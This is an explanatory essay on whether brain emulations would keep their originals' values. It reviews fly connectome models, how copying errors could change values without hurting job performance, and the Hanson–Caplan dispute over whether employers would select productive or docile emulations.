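# Would Brain Emulations Share Human Values, and Can Their Society Be Predicted from Ours?

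## What are brain emulations, and what would it mean to predict their society from ours?

A brain emulation is a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. The technology does not exist yet. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) describes the basic idea as scanning a brain in fine detail and using the scan to build software that, on suitable hardware, behaves in essentially the same way as the original. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who spent nine years in artificial intelligence research, has argued since 1994 that emulations could come to do most of the world's work. He also thinks that ordinary economics and social science are enough to sketch the society they would form. His critics doubt that emulations would stay similar enough to us for those tools to apply.

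### From a brain to a program

Making an emulation would take three stages. First, technicians would have to preserve a brain, cut it into manageable pieces and image all of it. The experts whom Sandberg and Bostrom consulted settled on a resolution of about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres, because the thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across. Hanson expects the first scans to destroy the brains they copy. Next, software would have to trace each cell through the images, find the synapses (the junctions where one cell signals to another), sort the cells into types and estimate the numbers that describe how each one responds. Finally, a computer would have to run the model, along with a simulated or robotic body and some surroundings.

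The builders would need a list of the brain's parts and connections, plus the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. The large-scale behaviour should then follow, even if the builders don't know how a brain produces thought. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, compares this to porting a program, which someone who knows the programming language can move to a new machine without understanding what it does. Someone designing a mind from scratch would have to work out what the program should be. That mind would have whatever goals its makers managed to give it, while a ported brain would have a person's memories, habits and motives, in a form that nobody could easily read or edit. Hanson assumes that for a long time people could change emulated minds only by tweaks, small alterations that don't require a full understanding of how the brain works.

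Emulation depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which means that there is some level of detail below which the particulars don't affect behaviour. Physicists can predict how a laser behaves without following its atoms, but they cannot ignore the small scales in a turbulent fluid. If brains are like turbulent fluids, emulation is infeasible. Most of the experts guessed that this level lies somewhere between the firing of individual neurons and the chemistry inside them.

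Even a good emulation would not repeat its original's life exactly. Brains are noisy and probably chaotic, so two runs from the same starting state would diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom require only that the emulation's behavior stay within the range expected of the original under the same noise. This divergence matters little for forecasting, because social science predicts how different kinds of people tend to behave, not what a particular person will say on a given day.

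Because an emulation is software, its operator can do things with it that nobody can do with a person. Loading its state into blank hardware creates a second mind with the same memories and mental habits, which then diverges from the first. An employer could train one worker and then make a million copies. A stored state also serves as a backup, and Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, estimates that emulations could afford to save one at least every five minutes of their own experience. The operator can pause an emulation and restart it later, send it to another city over a communication line, or delete it. The operator can also pay to run it faster. Running costs rise roughly in proportion to speed over a very wide range, and an emulation at a thousand times human speed experiences more than two and a half years in one calendar day.

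### The idea since 1994

Hanson's first version appeared in the magazine *Extropy*, where he called the copied minds uploads. There he already made his main argument, that if writing a human-level mind from scratch is very hard, ported brains may come first. Their numbers, he argued, can then grow as fast as factories build hardware for them, wages fall, and the population's values start to evolve. Hanson also took part in the May 2007 Oxford workshop behind Sandberg and Bostrom's report. The workshop dealt with whether and how anyone could build an emulation, and deliberately left social consequences aside. Hanson's 2016 book *The Age of Em* ("em" is his short form for an emulation) covered those consequences, and a revised paperback in 2018 added four sections and 18% more text.

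Hanson has not withdrawn the forecast, but he no longer limits it to emulations. The book assumes that when emulations arrive, other kinds of artificial intelligence will be less than halfway to human ability. He told Klein, who interviewed him for an MIT website, that it works out what follows *if* emulations are the first cheap human-level AI. By early 2026, his *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds* treated human-level AI and brain emulations as alternatives, either of which might arrive, and predicted that the wages of such minds would quickly fall to subsistence if regulation let them multiply. Hanson was still presenting the book's subject in *The Age of EM* (2026), a talk on the Foresight Institute's website, but his attention has mostly moved elsewhere. In September and October, his blog *Overcoming Bias* (2026) ran posts on cultural drift and the history of morality, with no title about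 emulations. He still stands by his account of what would follow if emulations came first, but leaves open whether they will. If other software reached human level first and cheaply, there would be little demand for emulated workers and much of the book's economics would no longer apply, though it would still be an open question whether copied people would go on behaving like people.

In Hanson's scenario, cheap emulations arrive within perhaps a century, into competitive and lightly regulated markets. They displace humans from most jobs, and humans retire on their investments in the new economy, far from the emulations' cities. Because emulations are so easy to copy, their wages fall close to subsistence, which is just enough to pay for the hardware, energy and services that keep them running. Most of the wages go to the thousand most productive clans, each consisting of all the copies descended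 from one scanned person, and these people are about as exceptional as Olympic gold medallists. A typical emulation runs a thousand times faster than a human, is fifty or more in subjective years, and works perhaps twelve hours of its subjective day, usually in a virtual office in one of a few hot, crowded cities. Spurs, copies that exist for one short task and then end or retire, do most of the work. The economy doubles every month or so. The era ends after a year or two of calendar time, which is a thousand years or more at the inhabitants' pace. Fitch notes in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future* that Hanson puts the odds of a completely accurate forecast at less than one in a thousand.

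### The inference in dispute

Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's, summarises the book's method in a hostile review: humans typically do X in situation Y, and emulations are copies of humans, so emulations will typically do X in situation Y. For example, most emulations in the scenario are subjectively old. Older humans prefer peace to excitement, and lie and commit crimes less often than the young, so by this method emulations will too. This is a first approximation, which assumes that emulations behave as humans would in the same situation and leaves known differences to be corrected later. In his reply to the review, *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson defends it by arguing that we use people today to understand people in the past in the same way.

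This apparently single step combines three claims about values. Here, as in Hanson's 1994 usage, "values" means all of a mind's preferences, desires, moral convictions and so on.

1. An emulation shares the values of the person it came from.
2. The population of emulations has the same spread of values as humanity.
3. Minds with the same values will behave in the same way under new conditions.

Even if every emulation is a perfect copy of a person, the population of emulations can be very different from humanity. Suppose the thousand residents of a town are all scanned flawlessly. Ten of them would gladly work long hours for pay that only covers their running costs, and the other 990 refuse to make copies on those terms. Employers want a million workers, so each of the ten ends up with 100,000 copies. Every emulation has its original's values, but the share willing to work on those terms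 has risen from 1% of residents to about 99.9% of emulations.

Hanson made this point himself in 1994, 22 years before Caplan's review. His example was a contract lawyer who has no strong feelings about having copies and will agree to one as long as it can earn a life worth living. Even a few such lawyers would keep copying themselves until pay in the trade fell near the lowest wage any of them would accept, and a large fraction of all contract lawyers would then be copies of one person. He concluded that the values of the few "with the most extreme values" would soon dominate among emulations.

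Neither Caplan nor Hanson thinks emulations would be a representative sample of humanity, but they disagree widely about what kind of person would be copied, and also about how much the skew undermines Hanson's predictions. In a later post, Caplan (2016) says that the entire analysis depends on which people get emulated, and that at least 90% of Hanson's details are wrong if they are the most robot-like people. To account for the skew, Hanson compares emulations to the few hundred most productive people alive today, whom he considers the best human analogy. This is sensible, but it only works if someone can say beforehand what kind of person would be copied.

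Even if we knew exactly who had been scanned, we would still have to predict how they would act in conditions no human has faced, such as deciding whether to create a copy of themselves that will end the same day. To predict what an emulation would do, Hanson has to find a similar human situation. In 1994 he compared the copy's end to being too drunk at a party to remember it later, since only the experience since the last copy is lost. A reader who thinks it is more like an execution will predict quite different behaviour from the same values. Hanson did not claim to have a comparison for everything, and he called it "hard to predict" whether emulations would want copies more or less than people now want children.

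Past societies raise the same difficulty in a milder form. In his reply to Caplan, Hanson notes that men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850. He takes this to show that workers can differ a good deal from us and still be similar enough for analogies to help. We can't tell from the hours alone whether those men cared less about leisure or were too poor to take time off. This matters for emulations because a copy of a present-day professional would have present-day values but earn something like nineteenth-century pay. The copy should work long hours too if poverty was the cause, but it might not if the cause was a different outlook on work.

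### Does the forecast assume that emulations are conscious?

Caplan's first complaint is that Hanson only pretends to avoid the philosophy of mind. Hanson says he will set aside questions such as whether an emulation is conscious, but Caplan thinks he then quietly assumes that emulations are "just as human as you or me". As evidence, Caplan points to how little Hanson writes about biological humans. In Caplan's view, an author who was agnostic, or could at least feign it, would have given them as many pages as emulations. Caplan also objects to Hanson calling emulations "descendants", a word that almost everyone else would keep for their biological posterity.

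Hanson replies that these complaints are about language and emphasis. He says he is applying the human sciences to emulations throughout, and that replacing the word "people" with a disclaimer every time would make the book unreadable. He adds that very little happens to biological humans during the era, so giving them equal space would have meant a very short book. This is a fair defense of the forecast, but it dismisses the criticism of the book a little too quickly. Caplan is right that calling emulations our descendants suggests a view about who our successors are. But the predictions about wages, cities and working hours would be the same without that word.

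It is possible to predict how emulations would behave without believing they would be conscious, as Caplan (2016) does. He thinks they "wouldn't really be conscious anyway" and would feel no more pain than paper in a shredder, but he predicts with some confidence that they would be heavily selected for docility and so would pose no serious threat to mankind.

The forecast requires an emulation to behave as its original would across the situations it covers. Sandberg and Bostrom list several levels of success for an emulation. At one level, its activity is more like that of the original brain than of any other, and it keeps most of that person's memories and skills. At a higher level, it can fill a social role, for instance by doing every task in a normal human job, and in the limiting case people who knew the original cannot tell which of the two is answering them. Consciousness and personal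 identity are further criteria. Sandberg and Bostrom judge that nothing up to and including the social role depends on strong metaphysical assumptions, and an employer pays only for the social role. If behaviour depended on some effect of consciousness that no computer could reproduce, the emulation would behave wrongly and its builders would notice. Matching behaviour is still a demanding condition, because an emulation that fooled its original's friends for an evening could still go astray after a subjective century of work.

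*Beliefs* about whether emulations are conscious still matter, because humans would act on them. Caplan (2016) expects that once people know an emulation has only machinery inside, they will treat it worse than a non-human mammal and more like a videogame character. Hanson responds with a 2007 survey in which Gray and colleagues asked people to judge the minds of 13 characters. The judgments reduced to two underlying factors, both of which correlated with liking a character and wanting it to be happy. Hanson argues that Caplan's prediction requires another large factor for what a creature is made of, which the survey did not find.

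The survey covered only thirteen characters, and Hanson himself says more data would be welcome. In *Philosophy Vs. Duck Tests*, he reports that he offered to bet on the result of a bigger survey and that Caplan declined, calling such analyses irrelevant. Caplan was more impressed by the low score participants gave one character, a "sociable" robot called Kismet. Kismet is weak evidence for his side too, since a robot built for social interaction is very different from a copy of someone's sister who remembers their childhood. The dispute matters because whether most emulations earn wages or live as slaves may depend partly on what humans believe about them.

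Emulations would also inherit their originals' beliefs about whether emulations are conscious. Hanson, in a talk titled *The Age of Em*, says that you would have to convince a new emulation that it is one, because it remembers being the human a moment before the scan. A copy of Caplan would start out convinced that emulations feel nothing. A forecaster has to predict things like how that copy would then bargain over its pay, and could not get the answer from a theory of consciousness.

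## Would a copied brain keep the values of the person it came from?

A perfect copy would start out with its original's values more or less by definition. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, describes such a copy as a model in which each neuron has a computational element that exactly duplicates its input and output behaviour. He includes the brain's non-neural parts and the parts inside neurons in the same way, "to the extent that these are relevant". So if a hormone keeps a mother attached to her children, a model without the hormone is not a perfect copy of her. The first engineers to switch on a human emulation will have an imperfect copy, built from what they managed to measure and guesses about the rest. We therefore need to know which parts of a brain carry a person's values, and whether anyone would notice if those parts were copied wrongly.

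### What a scan would have to capture

Scanners can already map the brain's wiring fairly well. The resulting map, called a connectome, shows which neurons connect to which, and through how many synapses. In flies, it explains quite a lot about how the brain works. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, gives the example of a ring of neurons that works as a compass, with activity moving around the ring as the fly turns. But fly brains differ little from one fly to the next, and Mineault contrasts them with the mammalian cortex, where learning accounts for much of the function. People presumably learn much of what they value, so two people with similar wiring could care about very different things.

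A connectome gives only the number of synapses in each connection, not the current each synapse passes, the delay, or the electrical properties of each cell. Modellers usually assume that a connection with twice as many synapses is twice as strong, but learning can change a connection's strength without adding or removing the connection. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) let a dopamine signal weaken some synapses while their simulated fly foraged. These synapses were onto the output neurons of the mushroom body, the part of a fly's brain that learns about smells. No connection appeared or disappeared, but the fly began to turn away from an odour it used to approach. This is about as close as a fly gets to a reversal of values, and a scan that recorded only wiring would look the same before and after.

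Wrong synapse strengths can also make a learned preference less specific. In the first network Minnick and colleagues built from the map, each odour they tried made about 68% of the mushroom body's main cells fire, compared with 5 to 10% in real flies. Training the network against one odour then weakened its response to a second odour just as much, even when the two shared no receptor types. The network learned to treat the two odours differently only after the researchers cut one class of synapse to 15% of its apparent strength.

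Brain chemistry is harder to map. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), notes that electron microscopes, which produced nearly all existing maps, show very little about which transmitters, receptors and ion channels a cell has. Brains also use hundreds of neuromodulators, chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons respond. Researchers can track only a small fraction of these in a living animal, and most models omit them. A mistake about a cell's transmitter can reverse the cell's effect in a model. In Minnick and colleagues' fly, the software that predicts transmitters from images labelled two large cells as exciting the mushroom body, but in living flies they inhibit it. In humans, many psychiatric and recreational drugs act on neuromodulators, and these drugs can change what people want and how they feel about others.

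Some of the hormones that act on the brain are made elsewhere in the body, so a scan of the brain alone would miss their sources. How hormones affect values is less clear than popular accounts suggest. Kosfeld, Heinrichs and colleagues (2005), in *Oxytocin increases trust in humans*, had men play a game in which one player can hand money to a stranger, who may or may not share the profit. Of the 29 players who had inhaled oxytocin, 13 handed over the maximum, compared with 6 of the 29 who had inhaled a placebo. But Declerck, Boone and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment with 677 people, in *A registered replication study on oxytocin and trust*, and found no effect on trust under conditions like the original ones. This is mildly good news for emulation because it suggests that one dose of one hormone doesn't easily change how people treat strangers, but it is much weaker evidence about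 a mind that has to do without every hormone for a subjective lifetime.

The body also sends the brain signals about its own state. A thirsty fly extends its proboscis, the feeding tube, when it tastes water. Minnick and colleagues' network did not respond to water alone, and it has no variable for thirst that could have changed this. The builders of a human emulation would have some choice about which bodily needs it feels. Scott Alexander explains in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of *The Age of Em* that emulations would never need food or water but would probably still need sleep, because that need is built into the brain. Hunger and a racing heart depend on signals from a body, so the builders have to supply something in their place, and their choice will affect what the emulation finds urgent. They have to pick some setting even if nobody wants to change anyone, and employers might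 later adjust it on purpose.

### Damage to character without damage to ability

Faults that change an emulation's values matter for Hanson's forecast mainly if the emulation can still do its work. Some patients with brain damage suggest that this is possible. Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, gave 50 short scenarios to six patients with damage on both sides of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area above the eyes, as well as to 12 patients with damage elsewhere and 12 people with none. The six had normal general intelligence and could state ordinary moral rules. Yet they were more willing than either comparison group to approve of harming one person directly to save several others, in cases that most people find agonising. In scenarios without that kind of conflict, they answered like everyone else. An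 employer who gave these patients a reasoning test would not have found the difference in their moral judgements. However, the group was small, and approving of an act on paper is very different from doing it.

Strohminger and Nichols (2015) surveyed a much larger sample in *Neurodegeneration and Identity*, with 248 relatives and friends of patients, mostly spouses and partners. Of the patients, 76 had frontotemporal dementia, one form of which damages the prefrontal cortex and can leave people dishonest, cold and indifferent to social rules. Another 114 had Alzheimer's disease, and 58 had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which mainly destroys control of movement. Respondents rated how much the patient had changed in moral traits such as honesty and loyalty, and in other traits such as curiosity and humour. They also answered four questions about whether the patient still seemed the same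 person.

Respondents rated whether the patient seemed "still the same person underneath" on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rating was 4.22 for ALS, 3.37 for Alzheimer's and 2.99 for frontotemporal dementia. Their ratings of how badly the illness impaired daily activities did not differ significantly, at 4.05, 3.81 and 3.92. Strohminger and Nichols fitted a statistical model to all three groups together. With other symptoms held constant, an increase of one standard deviation in moral change was associated with an increase of 0.73 standard deviations in perceived identity change. The corresponding increase for language loss was 0.15, and memory loss had no measurable effect.

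These numbers are the impressions of volunteers from online support groups. The same person rated both the moral change and the change of identity, so a wife who felt that she had lost her husband may have rated him as more changed on both. The patients were also far too ill to resemble a working emulation, and people with ALS struggle with daily activities because they can't move, unlike people with dementia. Still, the ratings suggest that how well someone manages daily activities doesn't show whether their character has changed. Most of the people who reported a change had lived with the patient for years.

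### What emulations could do by late 2026

Nobody has emulated a human or mouse brain. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, complete synapse-level maps exist only for small animals such as the roundworm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly. The largest mapped human sample is about a cubic millimetre of cortex, less than a millionth of the brain, and proofreaders have fully checked only 104 of its neurons. No one has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and proofreading the map another $7–21 billion, though better software has since greatly reduced the proofreading cost. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes human emulation as "likely a few decades away".

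Zanichelli and colleagues count a model as an emulation only if it produces the right behaviour through the same internal causes as the original. They contrast this with a language model trained on someone's diary, which might sound like the author but would probably make something up if asked about a childhood event that the diary doesn't mention. The same distinction applies to values. A model could answer familiar questions about her children just as the original person would, and then treat the children quite differently in a situation nobody had tested. Zanichelli and colleagues don't survey whether personality would be preserved, and there is not yet much evidence to survey, because the most complete models of an adult brain are of flies.

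In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of a whole fly brain in which every neuron follows the same simple rule, adding up its inputs and firing when they pass a threshold. The model predicted which neurons drive feeding and grooming, and experiments on real flies confirmed most of the predictions. In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems announced that it had connected a fly brain model of this kind to a simulated body. The company's video shows the fly stretching its legs, rubbing its front feet together and drinking from a bowl, according to Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*. But The Decoder reported in *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* that Eon had released only the code for the brain, not for the link to the body, which was the new part.

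That link can account for much of the behavior. Mineault looked into fly demonstrations that spread online in September 2026, including one of a fly playing the video game *Beat Saber*, and writes that "we have not uploaded flies". Most of those whose code he could find did not run the whole path from sensing to movement through the connectome. The *Beat Saber* fly was overtrained on a single track and made little use of what it saw.

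Minnick and colleagues avoided this problem by not training their network. They took the map of one female fly's brain and nerve cord, containing 172,433 neurons, kept every parameter at its published value, and tested 15 pathways with known functions. They set the criteria beforehand and repeated each test on a rewired network. Seven pathways passed, including the response to sugar, its suppression by bitter tastes, and the pathway from looming objects to the neuron that triggers an escape jump. They then put the network in a simulated body and had 20 simulated flies look for 32 odour sources in nine walled arenas. The flies reached 95% of the sources. Flies with rewired networks reached 18%, and flies that replayed the same leg commands with their senses off reached 2%.

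This looked like a fly that wants to find food and knows how. A month later Muñoz Arias (2026), in *The cyborg fly*, rebuilt the experiment and got a less flattering answer. His intact fly reached fewer sources than the original, 22.8 out of 32, but still far more than a rewired one (6.2). However, Minnick and colleagues had written a rule by hand that slowed the legs on the side with more odour, so that the fly turned towards the smell. The brain's contribution was one number, the valence, which measures how far the mushroom body's output favours approach over avoidance. Without the rule, the fly found 1.9 sources, the same as a random walk. With the rule on and the valence fixed at +1, it didn't matter what the brain was like:

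| Simulated brain, valence fixed at +1 | Odour sources reached, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| Intact | 23.5 |
| Rewired at random | 22.9 |
| Mushroom body pathway disabled | 24.8 |

The valence is the nearest thing to a value in any of these models, and it was easy to get right by accident. When Muñoz Arias ran the same loop with the connectome of a male fly, the randomly rewired brain kept a large positive valence and found more food than the intact one. We therefore can't tell from navigation scores like these whether the model wants what the fly wanted or just happens to have a positive number in the right place. The wiring did produce feeding responses and a reflex that resists a push on the leg, but coordinated walking and stable flight did not emerge in either fly.

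The model of the male fly backed away from a touch on the antenna and signalled take-off when a dark disc loomed, while the model of the female did neither. The two animals may have differed, or one map may be less complete than the other. Muñoz Arias did find gaps in the map of the female's visual system, but with only one animal of each sex, he cannot in general separate individual variation from reconstruction errors. All these tests also compare a model with what flies typically do. A copied person would need to be compared with the original person, because an emulation of a devoted father could be indifferent to his son and still be well within the range of human behaviour.

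### Would employers catch the bad copies?

Hanson answers worries about fidelity mostly with economics. Calum Chace objected that emulations would not start out as perfect replicas and that it was more likely "we will create a series of approximations of the target person". In Overcoming Bias' *Chace on Age of Em*, Hanson agrees that imperfect emulations would come first, but replies that they would be far less useful in most jobs, and that his scenario begins only once emulations are cheaper than humans for most jobs. He points out that a person on recreational drugs is a very good emulation of a normal person but much less valuable at work, so an emulation would have to be better than that before many employers wanted it.

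This argument is strong when applied to skill. Work requires memory, attention, judgement and tact all at once, and a crude copy would probably fail at several of them. The argument also applies to some values, because if an emulation had lost its original's patience or honesty with clients, its work would eventually show it. But employers pay for the work, so market demand protects only the values the work depends on.

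Suppose Anna, who has two teenage children, agrees to a brain scan. The builders of her emulation get everything right except one set of receptors, which in Anna's brain helped make her children matter to her. The emulation remembers the children, recognises their voices and knows what they like, but doesn't much care how they are.

The firm tests the emulation on 500 of Anna's old projects. It agrees with her original decisions 97% of the time, as often as Anna did when she redid a sample of them. Her clients talk to it and notice no difference. It meets its deadlines, admits its mistakes and is kind to junior colleagues. After a subjective year, the firm is satisfied and makes 10,000 copies. Anna used to spend an hour a day on her children. A faithful copy working twelve-hour days would take that hour off, but this one works through it and gets about 9% more done. The firm's tests were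 good tests of an engineer, but they didn't reveal this failure, which looks to the firm like a small improvement.

The drug analogy doesn't help with Anna's case. Hanson's examples are drugs that make people worse at their jobs, so their employers notice the problem. But plenty of people take medicines that affect their mood and still work normally. If such a medicine made someone care less about a sister, the sister would notice long before the employer did.

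Religion is another example. Hanson expects emulations to be religious, partly because religious behaviour correlates with productivity at work. That may give employers a reason to prefer to scan religious people, but it is much weaker evidence that a work test would detect a scan that had lost someone's faith. The correlation is between different people, and it could come from habits that faith helped to form years ago, which a copy might keep even if it lost the belief.

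Hanson could reply that a fault like Anna's is unlikely to affect only her affections. Brains use the same cells and chemicals for many purposes, so a missing receptor would probably disturb her concentration too, and the builders would have to fix it. I think this is his best defence, and it is probably right for large, general errors. It is weaker for errors that remain after the builders' repairs. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that passive recordings of brain activity are often not enough to determine a model's parameters uniquely, so many different settings fit the same data. Builders will therefore have to tune the emulation, and if they tune it until it can do Anna's job, they will stop at the first setting that works. Ten settings might produce equally good engineers who differ in how attached they are to Anna's children, and the work tests would not show the builders which setting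 is right.

Values would have to be tested directly. Before the scan, Anna could make several hundred real choices between money, free time, promises to friends and her children's interests, then repeat them a month later. When the emulation faces the same choices, its answers should differ from hers by no more than hers differed between the two sessions. Asking the emulation whether it feels any different would be much less useful. It might sincerely report that it loves its children only because it remembers saying so. Dementia patients, similarly, are often unaware of their condition, which is one reason Strohminger and Nichols questioned relatives instead.

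The children themselves would be better judges, but a test with them would take much longer. At a thousand times human speed, an emulation gets through a test year of engineering in about nine hours. To talk with human teenagers, it has to run at their pace, so a year of family life takes a year. An employer in a hurry has little reason to wait or pay for this. Anna does have a reason, and she could make the test a condition of being scanned if the builders want her badly enough to agree.

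## Who would be copied, and would they be chosen for ability or for obedience?

Anna can insist on a test of her affections only if the builders can't easily find an equally good engineer who makes no demands. In Hanson's scenario, copies of about a thousand people earn most of the wages, so a firm needs only a few originals and can be choosy. Hanson expects firms to choose the people who get the most done, while Caplan expects them to choose obedient ones.

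### Why a few people would supply most of the copies

Suppose that running any emulation costs $1 per subjective hour, and that in that hour a copy of Ben can process 20 insurance claims and a copy of Carol can process 19. Among humans, Ben's small lead would hardly matter, because he can only work his own hours and insurers also have to hire Carol and thousands of slower people. But an insurer can run as many copies of Ben as it has claims for, at 5 cents a claim, against 5.3 cents for Carol. Carol could accept less pay, but if pay barely covers the hardware, she has almost nothing to give up, so Ben's copies would get nearly all the work.

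The same process changes which jobs pay well. In a book passage that Caplan quoted on Econlib, Hanson argues that the most skilled emulations can be as plentiful as any others, so most of the extra pay for being smart or healthy disappears. Firms that now hire few lawyers because they are expensive would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors.

Different jobs suit different minds, so more than one clan can succeed. Hanson expects the leading clans to be known by single names, such as "John", and to discriminate against rarer clans, making it even harder for newcomers to break in. His figure of a thousand clans is a rough estimate, and he also considers a variation with many more viable clans. He thinks competition can start without a huge number of scans. Once a thousand humans have emulations competing for jobs and engineers have found a thousand useful tweaks, he expects almost all wages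 to be within about a factor of four of running costs.

### How far selection would shift other traits

Hanson reviewed dozens of articles on the traits of productive workers and concluded that emulations would tend to be married, religious, smart, gritty, mindful, extraverted, conscientious, agreeable and emotionally stable, and to rise early. His *Introduction* to the book has a much longer list, but many of its entries come from other parts of the scenario. For example, emulations would be peaceful mostly because they are old, and "recorded" and "priced" describe their surroundings more than their characters. He expects almost all their psychological features to stay near the human range.

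A made-up example helps show how strongly choosing people for productivity would affect the other traits of those chosen. Suppose that productivity as an emulation follows a bell curve, and that employers somehow find the best 1,000 of the world's 8 billion people. Their productivity would average about 5.3 standard deviations (a measure of spread) above the mean. Someone one standard deviation above the mean is ahead of about 84% of people.

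Any other trait shifts by 5.3 times its correlation with productivity, where a correlation of 0 means the two are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together exactly.

| Correlation with productivity | Average shift, in standard deviations | Percentile of the average founder | Founders below the human average, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.1 | 86th | about 140 |
| 0.3 | 1.6 | 95th | about 45 |
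| 0.5 | 2.7 | 99.6th | about 1 |

For personality, the top row is the most realistic. In 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues reanalysed decades of research on hiring and estimated that job performance correlates at 0.19 with conscientiousness and at 0.31 with tests of cognitive ability. An older, widely cited estimate for cognitive ability was 0.51, but no broad personality trait comes close to that.

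A shift of 1.1 standard deviations is roughly half the difference in average height between men and women. It would be noticeable in a large group, but there would be many exceptions. With a correlation of 0.2, the thousand founders would vary almost as much in conscientiousness as people do now. So even extreme selection for productivity would not by itself make emulations alike in character, unless copies of a handful of the thousand did most of the work.

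### Where the arithmetic could go wrong

Researchers estimate these correlations from ordinary workers, and the example extends them linearly to people whom almost no study has included. Careful clerks may outperform careless ones, but the best clerk in eight million may be no more careful than the best in a thousand. Past some point, extra care might only slow a person down. The studies also rely heavily on supervisors' ratings, and supervisors may give good marks to people who are easy to manage. In that case, the measure of performance already includes some of the obedience Caplan predicts.

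Hanson partly avoids the extrapolation by looking at today's elites, and says emulations would be about as elite as billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists. The medallists are a reasonable comparison, since they won by doing a well-defined task better than anyone else. The other two groups are less useful as a guide to personality. A head of state got the job by beating rivals for a single position, and many billionaires owe a lot to luck and to owning the right company at the right time. An employer who wants a million accountants is looking for the mind that does the most accounting per dollar of hardware, which may belong to someone nobody has heard of. That person would also have to be content to be one of a million copies, and heads of state may not be.

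Some of the correlations may come from circumstances that a scan would not copy. If married people work better because a spouse supports them at home, the copy of a married worker would lose that advantage unless the spouse was copied too. Early risers may do well because offices open early. In a virtual office, the day can start whenever each worker is at her best, so an employer would have no reason to prefer early risers.

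The first scans destroy the brain, so employers can choose only from people who will accept that, or whose guardians will. Suppose that one person in a thousand would. The best 1,000 of these 8 million people would average 3.9 standard deviations above the mean in productivity, and a trait correlated with it at 0.2 would shift by 0.8 standard deviations instead of 1.1. But if willingness to be scanned also follows a bell curve and is unrelated to productivity, the founders would average 3.4 standard deviations above the mean in willingness, making them nearly as unusual in that as in productivity. Hanson's list of traits comes from studies of productive workers who were not selected for this willingness.

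A reader reviewing Hanson's book on Hardcover makes a similar point about the first scans, and adds that in a world copied from a few hundred people, individual peculiarities would matter more than general trends. This depends on how unequal the clans are. With a thousand clans of equal size, chance would typically move the average of a trait unrelated to productivity by only 0.03 standard deviations. If ten clans supplied 80% of the workers, the typical chance shift would be about 0.25, still much smaller than the 1.1 from selection. But there are hundreds of traits, and some would end up far from the human average for reasons no forecaster could have known. Within a single trade the reader is clearly right, because if every claims handler in the city is a copy of Ben, they all share his peculiarities, such as a hatred of being interrupted.

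### Caplan's case for docile slaves

All of this assumes that employers want the most productive people. Caplan asks why they wouldn't prefer "humble workaholics with minimal personal life" who serve without complaint. In a post replying to Hanson, Caplan sets out his reasoning in five steps:

1. Most people would not see emulations as human, so their legal systems wouldn't either.
2. Humans would at first control which brains to copy and what conditions the copies wake up in. With no moral or legal barrier, they would follow their own interests, and slavery would be one of the options.
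3. Apart from morals and law, an owner's only selfish reason not to treat workers as slaves is that he doesn't know exactly what they can do. Being able to pick docile workers weakens even that reason.
4. Copying removes the ignorance. An owner can run a few dozen copies under life-or-death incentives, see what they achieve, and then threaten every later copy with terrible pain for doing worse.
5. Human control would not loosen with time. Kindness gets more expensive as the number of emulations grows, and minds selected for docility are unlikely to organise a revolt.

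Caplan points out that historical slave owners often mixed punishments with rewards such as cash and better treatment, he thinks because they couldn't tell a lazy slave from a weak one. An owner who threatened to execute everyone below the 90th percentile of output would have to kill 90% of his slaves. But an owner whose workers are all copies of one exceptional person, whose ability he has already measured, can set a quota that each of them can just meet, and he rarely has to carry out the threat.

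Caplan concludes that "a large majority" of emulations would effectively be slaves "with little human personality". On that basis, he estimates that at least 90% of the book's details are wrong. Asked to grade the book, Caplan (2016) rated its accuracy at the 20th percentile of what social science professors would achieve on the same task, and its number of forecasts at the 99th percentile or higher.

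Hanson and Caplan also argued about this at a public debate in New York in October 2016. According to the Creators column *What Will Happen When the Robots Take Over?*, Hanson said that emulations would be modelled on the very best workers, and Caplan said that we would scan only the most docile people.

Caplan's first step concerns sympathy, and the survey evidence on how people judge other minds doesn't settle it. He and Hanson disagree about how much sympathy matters in general, not only toward emulations. Caplan thinks that sympathy, even between strangers, hugely influences how courts and employers behave, and that without it modern slaves would earn their owners much more than free workers do. Hanson's impression from the economics literature, which he describes in *My Caplan Turing Test*, is that efficiency usually decides who wins in law, with sympathy as a real but minor distortion,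 and that firms have far more trouble measuring and motivating their workers than Caplan thinks.

Hanson has a more specific objection to the second step. The first people worth scanning are successful professionals at the peak of their careers, and they would not survive the scan. In *Caplan Debate Status*, he argues that either these people think of emulations as human and expect decent treatment, or someone has to kill them against their will. This is a good argument about how the era begins, but it shows little about how it continues. A promise made to a volunteer protects her copies only as long as someone enforces it. Hanson himself says that if slavery were legal and even one productive emulation were enslaved, its copies could fill a whole slave sector. He therefore rests most of his case on the claim that slavery would be a poor way to get work done.

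### Would threats get good work out of an emulation?

In his first reply to Caplan, Hanson argues that, according to research on motivating workers, threats of pain are useful only for the most routine physical labour. Employers who need creativity, careful thought or initiative use other incentives. He asks whether anyone thinks torture would make today's few hundred most productive people more productive in the long run.

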